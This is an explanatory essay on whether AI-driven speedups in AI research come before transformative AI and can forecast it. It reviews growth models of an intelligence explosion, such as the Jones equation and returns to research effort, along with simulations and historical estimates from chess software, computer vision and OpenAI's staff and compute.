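# Does faster AI research come before transformative AI and predict it?

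## The argument and its premises

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design machines better than itself, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

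In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also wrote that somebody would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. The date was wrong, and his reasoning could not have supplied a better one, because it covers only what happens once the machine exists, not what anyone would see beforehand. Many forecasters now try to fill that gap by arguing that AI will speed up research inside AI companies for some time before it changes the wider economy, so that faster research would serve as a warning.

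Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start with AI systems that do part of the research and are far less capable than Good's machine. The group includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems get better and faster at research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They would call this an intelligence explosion if it compressed years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

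The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But this estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need about as much computation as today's systems do. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a less favourable case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the think tank Forethought. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation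 to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the systems needed less computation.

Chan and colleagues list four obstacles to the loop:

- Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and additional researchers often duplicate each other's work.
- Research needs chips for experiments and data for training.
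- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some processes take a long time whoever runs them. A large training run can last three months or more.

They call the evidence preliminary and mixed but conclude that the loop could get past all four. They think productivity gains so far have not reached the level the loop requires. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably" because a machine that designs better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion if discoveries get harder fast enough, or if one scarce input holds back the others.

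### Three claims that often travel together

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cunningham and colleagues similarly compare the possible consequences of the feedback loop with the Enlightenment.

Anyone who treats research speed as a warning of transformative AI is making three claims, each of which can be true while another is false. The first is that the feedback loop between AI and AI research compounds, so progress keeps getting faster. The second is that research uplift, the factor by which AI raises a developer's total effective research effort, appears before broad economic effects. The third is that research uplift therefore predicts transformative AI.

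Faster AI research could come before transformative AI even if progress doesn't compound. In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even as the workforce grows. If the second doubling took only three papers, it would take 1.5 months, and progress would speed up. In the slowing case, AI has still greatly increased research effort early on. Transformative AI might arrive anyway because companies keep buying chips, and then the prediction would come true without any compounding.

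AI progress could also compound without transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output across the economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. A company's systems might get steadily better at cutting the cost of training, where a computer can score every attempt, but improve slowly at work whose quality is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might happen to find a method, such as learning from far fewer examples, that quickly makes the progress broad. Without such a discovery, research uplift would come first and keep growing, and a forecaster who took it as a sign of economic transformation would be wrong.

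Faster AI research also might not come before transformative AI. More capable AI earns revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any automated research. Economic effects would then come first, or at the same time.

Even if faster AI research reliably comes before transformative AI, that order alone is a poor basis for a forecast. The speedup's predictive value depends on how much more often it occurs in worlds heading for transformative AI than in other worlds. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles research effort by some date in 90 per cent of the worlds where transformative AI follows within ten years, and in 60 per cent of the rest. Observing the doubling then multiplies the odds of transformative AI by 1.5, which raises a forecast of 20 per cent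 to about 27 per cent. If the doubling occurred in only 10 per cent of the other worlds, observing it would raise the forecast to about 69 per cent.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. AI can do a growing share of AI research. If this is false, the tasks left to people set the pace, and speeding up everything else soon stops helping.
2. Developers adopt it quickly. If this is false, the ability to speed up research exists but research does not get faster, and the early warning never appears.
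3. Extra research effort still yields enough progress. If this is false, the loop runs down, because discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows.
4. Progress does not stall for lack of chips or data. If this is false, a huge automated workforce waits for experiments it cannot run or for data it does not have.
5. The resulting capabilities carry over to the wider economy. If this is false, AI becomes very good at improving AI and research uplift predicts little beyond more research uplift.

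The premises about research tasks and adoption matter most for the order of events. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect automation to reach AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automates it gains a large edge over its rivals. AI companies also know their own workflows best and use new systems internally first. Early internal use supports treating faster AI research as a warning of transformative AI, but it also weakens that warning, because a good deal of the automation could happen where outsiders wouldn't see it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that AI actually does, because slow diffusion or regulation could keep people in the job.

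Compounding depends more on the returns to research effort and on chips and data. In growth models, the third premise becomes an exact condition. If research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, algorithmic efficiency must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Slow processes such as training runs fit the premises less neatly. They limit how fast the loop can run, but developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

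Chan and colleagues don't include the step from AI research to the wider economy among the four obstacles, but they discuss it later in their paper. They write that even AI that surpassed people in general might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, new supply chains of specialised materials and compliance with regulation take time. Evidence that the loop works inside a company does little to settle whether its effects would reach the wider economy.

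### Where AI progress comes from

Developers improve AI with more training compute (the computing power used to train a model), better algorithms, and more or better data. Forethought gives GPT-3 as an example of the effect of compute. It was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Algorithms, in the loose sense common in this debate, include the design of the network, the training method and the software that lets a finished model use tools. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. It is unclear how far that method extends to fields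 such as biology, where feedback is slower and costs more.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Forecasters often multiply efficiency by the amount of compute to get "effective compute". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of a model trained with twice the compute and with algorithms twice as efficient, which represents a fourfold increase in effective compute.

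These measures need some way to decide that two models perform equally well. This is difficult when the models are years apart, because a test that challenged GPT-2 is trivial for a current model, and GPT-2 would have scored near zero on a test that challenges current models. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to solve this problem by combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method, which links tests of different difficulty wherever the same models have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI explains that the statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. A model gets a higher score by doing well on harder tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025,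 scores 150.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, warns that the index reduces many different abilities to one number and supports only comparisons between models, so a score of 150 means nothing on its own. A specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark, so the index could climb during a narrow acceleration while the economy hardly changed.

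Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Progress on the ECI has already accelerated once. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. The faster trend began with a new type of model and does not prove that AI was doing the research.

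### From individual speed-up to research uplift

To find out whether AI is causing an acceleration, we have to measure how much it helps the people doing the work. The simplest measure is the individual speed-up, which is how much faster one person finishes given tasks with AI than without it. Even this is hard to measure, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) therefore separates the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. These three can differ widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, says his colleagues now generate plenty of code that they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps how the tasks in a project depend on each other. AI may produce such code more than twenty times faster than a person could, but the project gains very little.

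Kwa also estimates how much research uplift results from faster coding. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it took up half of the working time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an increase in the researcher's total output of 8 to the power of 0.5, or a factor of about 2.8. Research also depends on compute, which AI assistance does not increase. Using Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that labour counts for 55 per cent of the result and compute for 45 per cent, Kwa raises 2.8 to the power of 0.55 and gets a research uplift of about 1.8.

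The result depends much more on the share of time spent on coding than on whether coding and other research work can substitute for each other. Over a wide range of assumptions about substitution, the researcher's output still rises by a factor of 2.75 to 2.9. Kwa assumed that coding takes half the time because this was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If it takes 30 per cent, the same formulas give 1.9 for the researcher and 1.4 for the company. The code count may also overstate the gain, since AI tends to write more lines for the same function. When Kwa allows for that, and for AI helping less with the code that matters most, the researcher's figure falls to around 2. Any help with reading, planning or writing would raise it. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

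A research uplift of 1.8 would not permanently make capabilities improve 1.8 times as fast. If the easy discoveries have already been made, some of the additional effort only offsets the greater difficulty of those that remain. Progress can also accelerate without any research uplift, when a company buys chips at a faster rate than before.

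## Growth models of automated research

Once AI does AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Charles Jones published a model of these kinds of opposing effects in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers kept rising. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked when automation by AI could make growth accelerate, or even explode. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of how quickly AI might go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of the AI feedback loop to the 2017 and 2023 works.

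### The Jones equation

Applied to AI research, Jones's equation reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. R is the research effort at that moment. (The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.)

The exponent λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) is greater than 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size improves efficiency at half its initial percentage rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

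Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. Research effort raises this growth rate and past progress lowers it. While people do the research, R grows only if companies hire more researchers. For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

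Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. As in the earlier example of AI researchers writing papers, the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A turns the growth rate into A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency, without any new people or chips. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

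The threshold is 1 because each doubling of research effort has to pay for the next one, which is twice as large.

Replacing R with A also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it by the same proportion. These reductions can differ, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the compute needed to run models, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can supply.

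The model is attractive because researchers can in principle estimate r from historical data before any research is automated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the loop should accelerate once better algorithms multiply those inputs. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought makes this comparison, measuring research inputs by the number of human researchers, and finds that software has probably improved faster.

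Epoch AI objects that adding parallel workers may help less in automated research than it has in the past. The historical record covers workforces that grew from hundreds of people to thousands, while an automated workforce might consist of millions of copies of a few models that produce similar ideas. If these copies duplicate more of each other's work than people do, λ is lower than it was in the past, and so is r.

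### A worked example

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Raising β to 0.75, which makes ideas harder to find, lowers r to 0.8, and each doubling then takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before.

| Months | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 | 4 |
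| Second doubling | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Eleventh doubling | 2 | 11 |
| Twenty-first doubling | 1 | 32 |
| First ten doublings together | 30 | 67 |
| First twenty doublings together | 45 | 256 |
| All later doublings included | about 60 | no finite total |

When r is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would take only about 60 months in total. The curve becomes vertical at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

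Physical limits would end the series before that date. Infinite efficiency would mean doing expert work with no computation. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no software will let a basic calculator match a top human expert. They guess that algorithms could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after AI has taken over the research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, so the series in the example would stop between month 45 and month 58. It would slow down earlier, because improvements would become scarce near the limit.

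The two columns still differ greatly in the long run, but much less in the first year. A millionfold gain in efficiency, or twenty doublings, takes less than four years when r is 1.2 and more than 21 years when r is 0.8. After twelve months, however, efficiency has risen about ninefold in the first case and nearly sevenfold in the second. Anyone who saw research speed up in that first year would need very good measurements to know whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

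### When AI does only part of the research

The example starts with full automation, but AI will help with research long before it does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for progress to accelerate by itself that also covers this earlier period. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Past progress affects new progress directly, because existing algorithms make new improvements easier or harder to find, and indirectly, because more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the indirect effect by multiplying the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency by the elasticity of new progress to capabilities. The condition is met if the direct and indirect effects add up to more than one.

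The Jones equation is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β, or 0.5 in the first version of the example. When research is fully automated, one per cent more efficiency also gives one per cent more researchers, which adds 0.6 per cent more progress. The total effect is 1.1, and growth accelerates because this is above 1. If β is 0.75, the total is 0.85 and growth does not accelerate.

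Suppose instead that β is 0.5 but people still do much of the research, so that one per cent more efficiency brings only 0.3 per cent more progress through AI. The total is then 0.8. Research is faster than it would be without AI, but growth still slows unless the company hires more people or buys more chips. The total rises above one only when the loop contributes more than 0.5. A company could therefore report growing research uplift for years without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation for 2026, the loop is below this threshold but getting stronger.

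Elasticities can also fall. If an acceleration begins, that doesn't mean it will last.

### Growth spurts and missing tasks

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could lead to a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. AI makes the second process ten times as efficient but doesn't improve the first. The total compute falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Another tenfold improvement to the second process lowers the total to 50.5 units, a further gain of only 9 per cent. However much AI improves the second process, overall efficiency can't more than double unless the first process improves too.

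A spurt can also end because an algorithm can't be improved any further. Kernels, for example, are small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a company's kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double the speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to boost progress most where results take few resources to check, such as in making finished models cheaper to run. They expect smaller boosts in designing new model architectures, where a proper test takes many resources. This makes research speed harder to use as a warning of transformative AI. During a temporary spurt, AI would be accelerating measured progress, but the trend would be a poor guide to the following year.

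Tadepalli finds a similar problem in how the Jones equation treats the research workforce. The equation represents research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

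Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that depend on each other. AI progress then does two things. It increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it increases the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks, which is efficiency. Both have to improve fast enough:

- If only efficiency improves, AI produces vast amounts of work on the tasks it can do, and everything then waits for the people who do the rest.
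- If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. It's like teaching the same small staff new skills without hiring anyone.

In this model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even though AI never takes over the last task. Whether it does depends only on how fast the human share of the work shrinks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the upper limit on research about sixfold. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, halving that share would only double the limit.

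Tadepalli estimates how fast that share is shrinking using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This relies on the strong assumption that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the 96 timed tasks in METR's test. Much of the work of leading a research programme has no clear beginning or end, so nobody can time it this way.

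Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Capability improved fast enough in 85 per cent of them and efficiency in 56 per cent. Both conditions held in 49 per cent. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the runs, so AI's inability to do some research tasks may matter less than the number of AI researchers a company can run. But the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments and training could still stop an acceleration that meets both conditions.

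### How much progress the loop could produce

Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how far and how fast progress will go, which a forecaster can't work out just from knowing that r is greater than 1. It starts when a company has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips. They draw values at random for three main parameters.

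| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labour. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed supply 900 times as much thinking, but they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. A simple version of the growth model gives a speed-up of about 15. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked for an overall estimate and 28 when asked about separate sources of speed-up. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

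The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden start from a rough estimate that training the first such AI systems will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning. They add guesses about how much better than the brain a system could learn with better data and no biological constraints. As software approaches the limit, they reduce r by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero there.

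Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that the loop would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit at least ten years into one. They put the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into four months at 40 per cent, and at least ten years at 10 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone means six years of software progress.

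The following figures come from running the simulation by hand with every parameter at its median. Before automation, software doubles every three months. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. The initial speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The ninth doubling takes slightly under 10 days, but by then r has fallen below 1, and later doublings take longer. About 26 doublings fit into the first year, which is six and a half years of software progress at the old rate. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old rate, there would have been 32.

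In this middle case, compounding adds nothing over the full year, so all of the gain comes from the initial jump. The more dramatic results require a higher r and more distant limits. The size of the first jump may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than whether the loop later accelerates, and it is also easier to observe.

A fourth parameter, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, determines how strongly r affects the pace. Davidson and Houlden's median value for it is lower than the value in the worked example above, because they count experimental compute as half of what drives research. With the same r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.93 times.

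Davidson and Houlden's probability that progress will accelerate at all is also about 60 per cent, but this mostly reflects the range they assume for r. They draw r from between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal weight on equal ratios, which puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1. A different range would give a different result. They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

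They also tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, starting with a boost of only 10 per cent, and the main conclusion held. This version is closer to the argument that faster research will serve as a warning, because research speeds up for several years before AI can do all of it.

### Linked research sectors

AI depends on technologies other than software, and it could do research in those too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than diminishing returns.

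Sectors that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose that one per cent more progress in software raises the rate of new software progress by 0.8 per cent, and that the same is true of chip design. Because 0.8 is below one, each field alone slows down. If one per cent more progress in either field also speeds up the other by 0.3 per cent, then a one per cent gain in both raises the rate of new progress in each by 1.1 per cent, and the pair accelerates. For larger networks, the general test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a table of such effects, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds one.

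In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this, provided AI takes over tasks quickly enough, which fits Tadepalli's result.

However, the simulation is weak evidence about whether research will be automated before other work, because it assumes that order. It starts with an economy in which AI does all of the software research and very little else.

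Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, combine loops more simply, by adding up their values of r. They put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent with software alone, about 75 per cent with research on chip technology added, and about 90 per cent with robots that build chip factories added as well. These are judgements about what is technically possible and leave out regulation and other human causes of delay.

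The historical example is human population growth. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways of farming, so food supplies more than doubled when the population doubled. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 to reach 800 million and 140 to reach 1.6 billion. The next two doublings took 60 and 40 years.

The additional feedback loops make an acceleration more likely but less useful as an early warning. Chip factories need money, materials and customers, so if AI progress accelerated only with the help of chip production, much of the economic change would already be under way.

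### How long each round takes

In the Jones equation, improvement is continuous, but a company has to develop an improvement, train or modify a model, and put it to work before the next round can begin. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it changes what is mathematically possible.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains are, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. If rounds get shorter quickly enough, infinitely many fit into a finite period. For example, rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Efficiency would then become infinite by the end of that year even if every round added the same amount. Ord proves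 that a singularity requires both that the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and that the gains add up without limit.

By the twenty-first doubling in the worked example, efficiency has to double within a month, but one large training run can take three months. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which developers use part of each software improvement to make training faster, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. Their results hardly changed. But this variant lets training get shorter indefinitely, while Ord expects it to reach a minimum. The disagreement has little effect on the first few years of progress, since Davidson and Houlden's own limits would stop the loop well before progress became infinite.

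On the path Ord thinks most plausible, progress is roughly exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each round of research. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. The acceleration would be temporary, and it would happen during the transition from human to AI research, which is when forecasters hope to see a warning of transformative AI.

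Growth rates that rise from month to month would not prove that a singularity was coming. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. In the Jones equation, faster-than-exponential growth always leads to a singularity, but only because the equation uses powers of A. Ord gives a plausible alternative in which each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grows. With the right mathematical form, this produces a curve that becomes extremely steep but never vertical. Measurements over a few years can't show which form is correct, because the outcome depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels of AI that nobody has built yet.

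Whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The ECI has the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index when they calculate the strength of the loop.

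None of this makes rapid progress unlikely, because rapid progress doesn't require the loop to sustain itself. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

### What the models leave open

Growth models are most useful for finding out which unknowns matter. Tadepalli tested how much learning each uncertain input exactly would reduce the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates by itself. Knowing how fast the efficiency of running AI models improves would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Progress accelerated by itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency improvements, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

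Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Growth models cannot narrow that range, because the rate has to be measured in actual AI systems. Tadepalli therefore describes 49 per cent as the share of simulations that produced a self-sustaining acceleration, given inputs chosen to cover the published evidence, and not as the probability of one. Both this figure and Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent are close to 50 per cent because the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1. A modest error in measuring either research effort or efficiency is enough to move the estimate of r from one side to the other.

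## Historical data on the returns to research effort

Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, each doubling of effort came with two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. If effort doubled every six months instead, r is 0.5.

This division works only when progress has been steady. If a company stops hiring, its researchers keep making discoveries but effort is no longer growing, so the calculation divides by zero and r looks infinite. If the company doubles its staff in a month, r looks close to zero because the new people have had no time to discover anything. In the Jones equation, the ratio is too high when progress is slowing down and too low when it is speeding up.

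### The US economy

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the number of researchers in the United States with total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. At 0.32, research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once.

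*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) added random shocks to the Jones equation, fitted it to the same data, and got an r of about 0.25. But it could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. The ratio is reliable if one already assumes that research effort drives productivity, but the data alone give only weak support for that assumption.

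The economy-wide value may also be a poor guide to any one technology. Tom Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, the type used for AI, between 2006 and 2022. Forethought cautions that both figures may be somewhat too high, but they are so far from 0.3 that an estimate for AI has to come from data on software itself.

### Chess programs and other software

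Erdil and colleagues' best software data came from the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform, and efficiency by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. But fitting the full equation to 255 data points gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

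The difference shows how much the assumption of steady progress matters. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The fitted values imply that Stockfish was improving much faster than its developers could sustain, partly because a switch to neural networks in 2020 caused a large jump. Simple division assumes that this temporary pace would continue. The better estimate is below 1, but its margin of error is too wide to exclude a value slightly above 1.

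For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of improvement. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
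| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

One number per field is not enough to fit an equation, so Erdil and colleagues started with a wide range of possible values, from about 0.03 to 37, and used each field's number to narrow it. They could not test whether the equation suited these fields.

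Some of the inputs are also rough. The two-year doubling time for logic solvers is based on one paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the usual assumption that hardware doubles every two years. The number of researchers depends on how broadly the field is defined. In a young field, a narrow definition gives a count that starts low and grows quickly, so the estimate of r is lower than it would be with a broad definition.

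### Estimates for AI software

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson start from the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision and from a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that found r to be at least as high for language models. They add a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4.

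They then raise their estimate to account for progress that these figures leave out. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from improvements made after training, such as software that lets a model use tools, and including these might double r. Including new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly omit, might double it again. Their best guess is that r has been between 1 and 4.

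Eth and Davidson halve the range for r to between 0.5 and 2 for the software-only path, because past researchers had more chips every year and automated researchers would not. They conclude that r probably exceeds 1, but the size of this last correction is a judgement. If they had cut the range by three quarters instead of half, its upper end would have been 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) quantified that correction. They first measured research effort by published papers, as is usual, and got central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if such values persisted after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

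But counting papers misses much of the research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip some layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves out the people who developed it. It also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. As continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of these factors, that is 0.85 and 1.3. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight because it accounted for roughly that share of research spending. The calculation is then:

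- Growth of effort: ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15
- Growth of efficiency, which roughly tripled each year: 1.1
- r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

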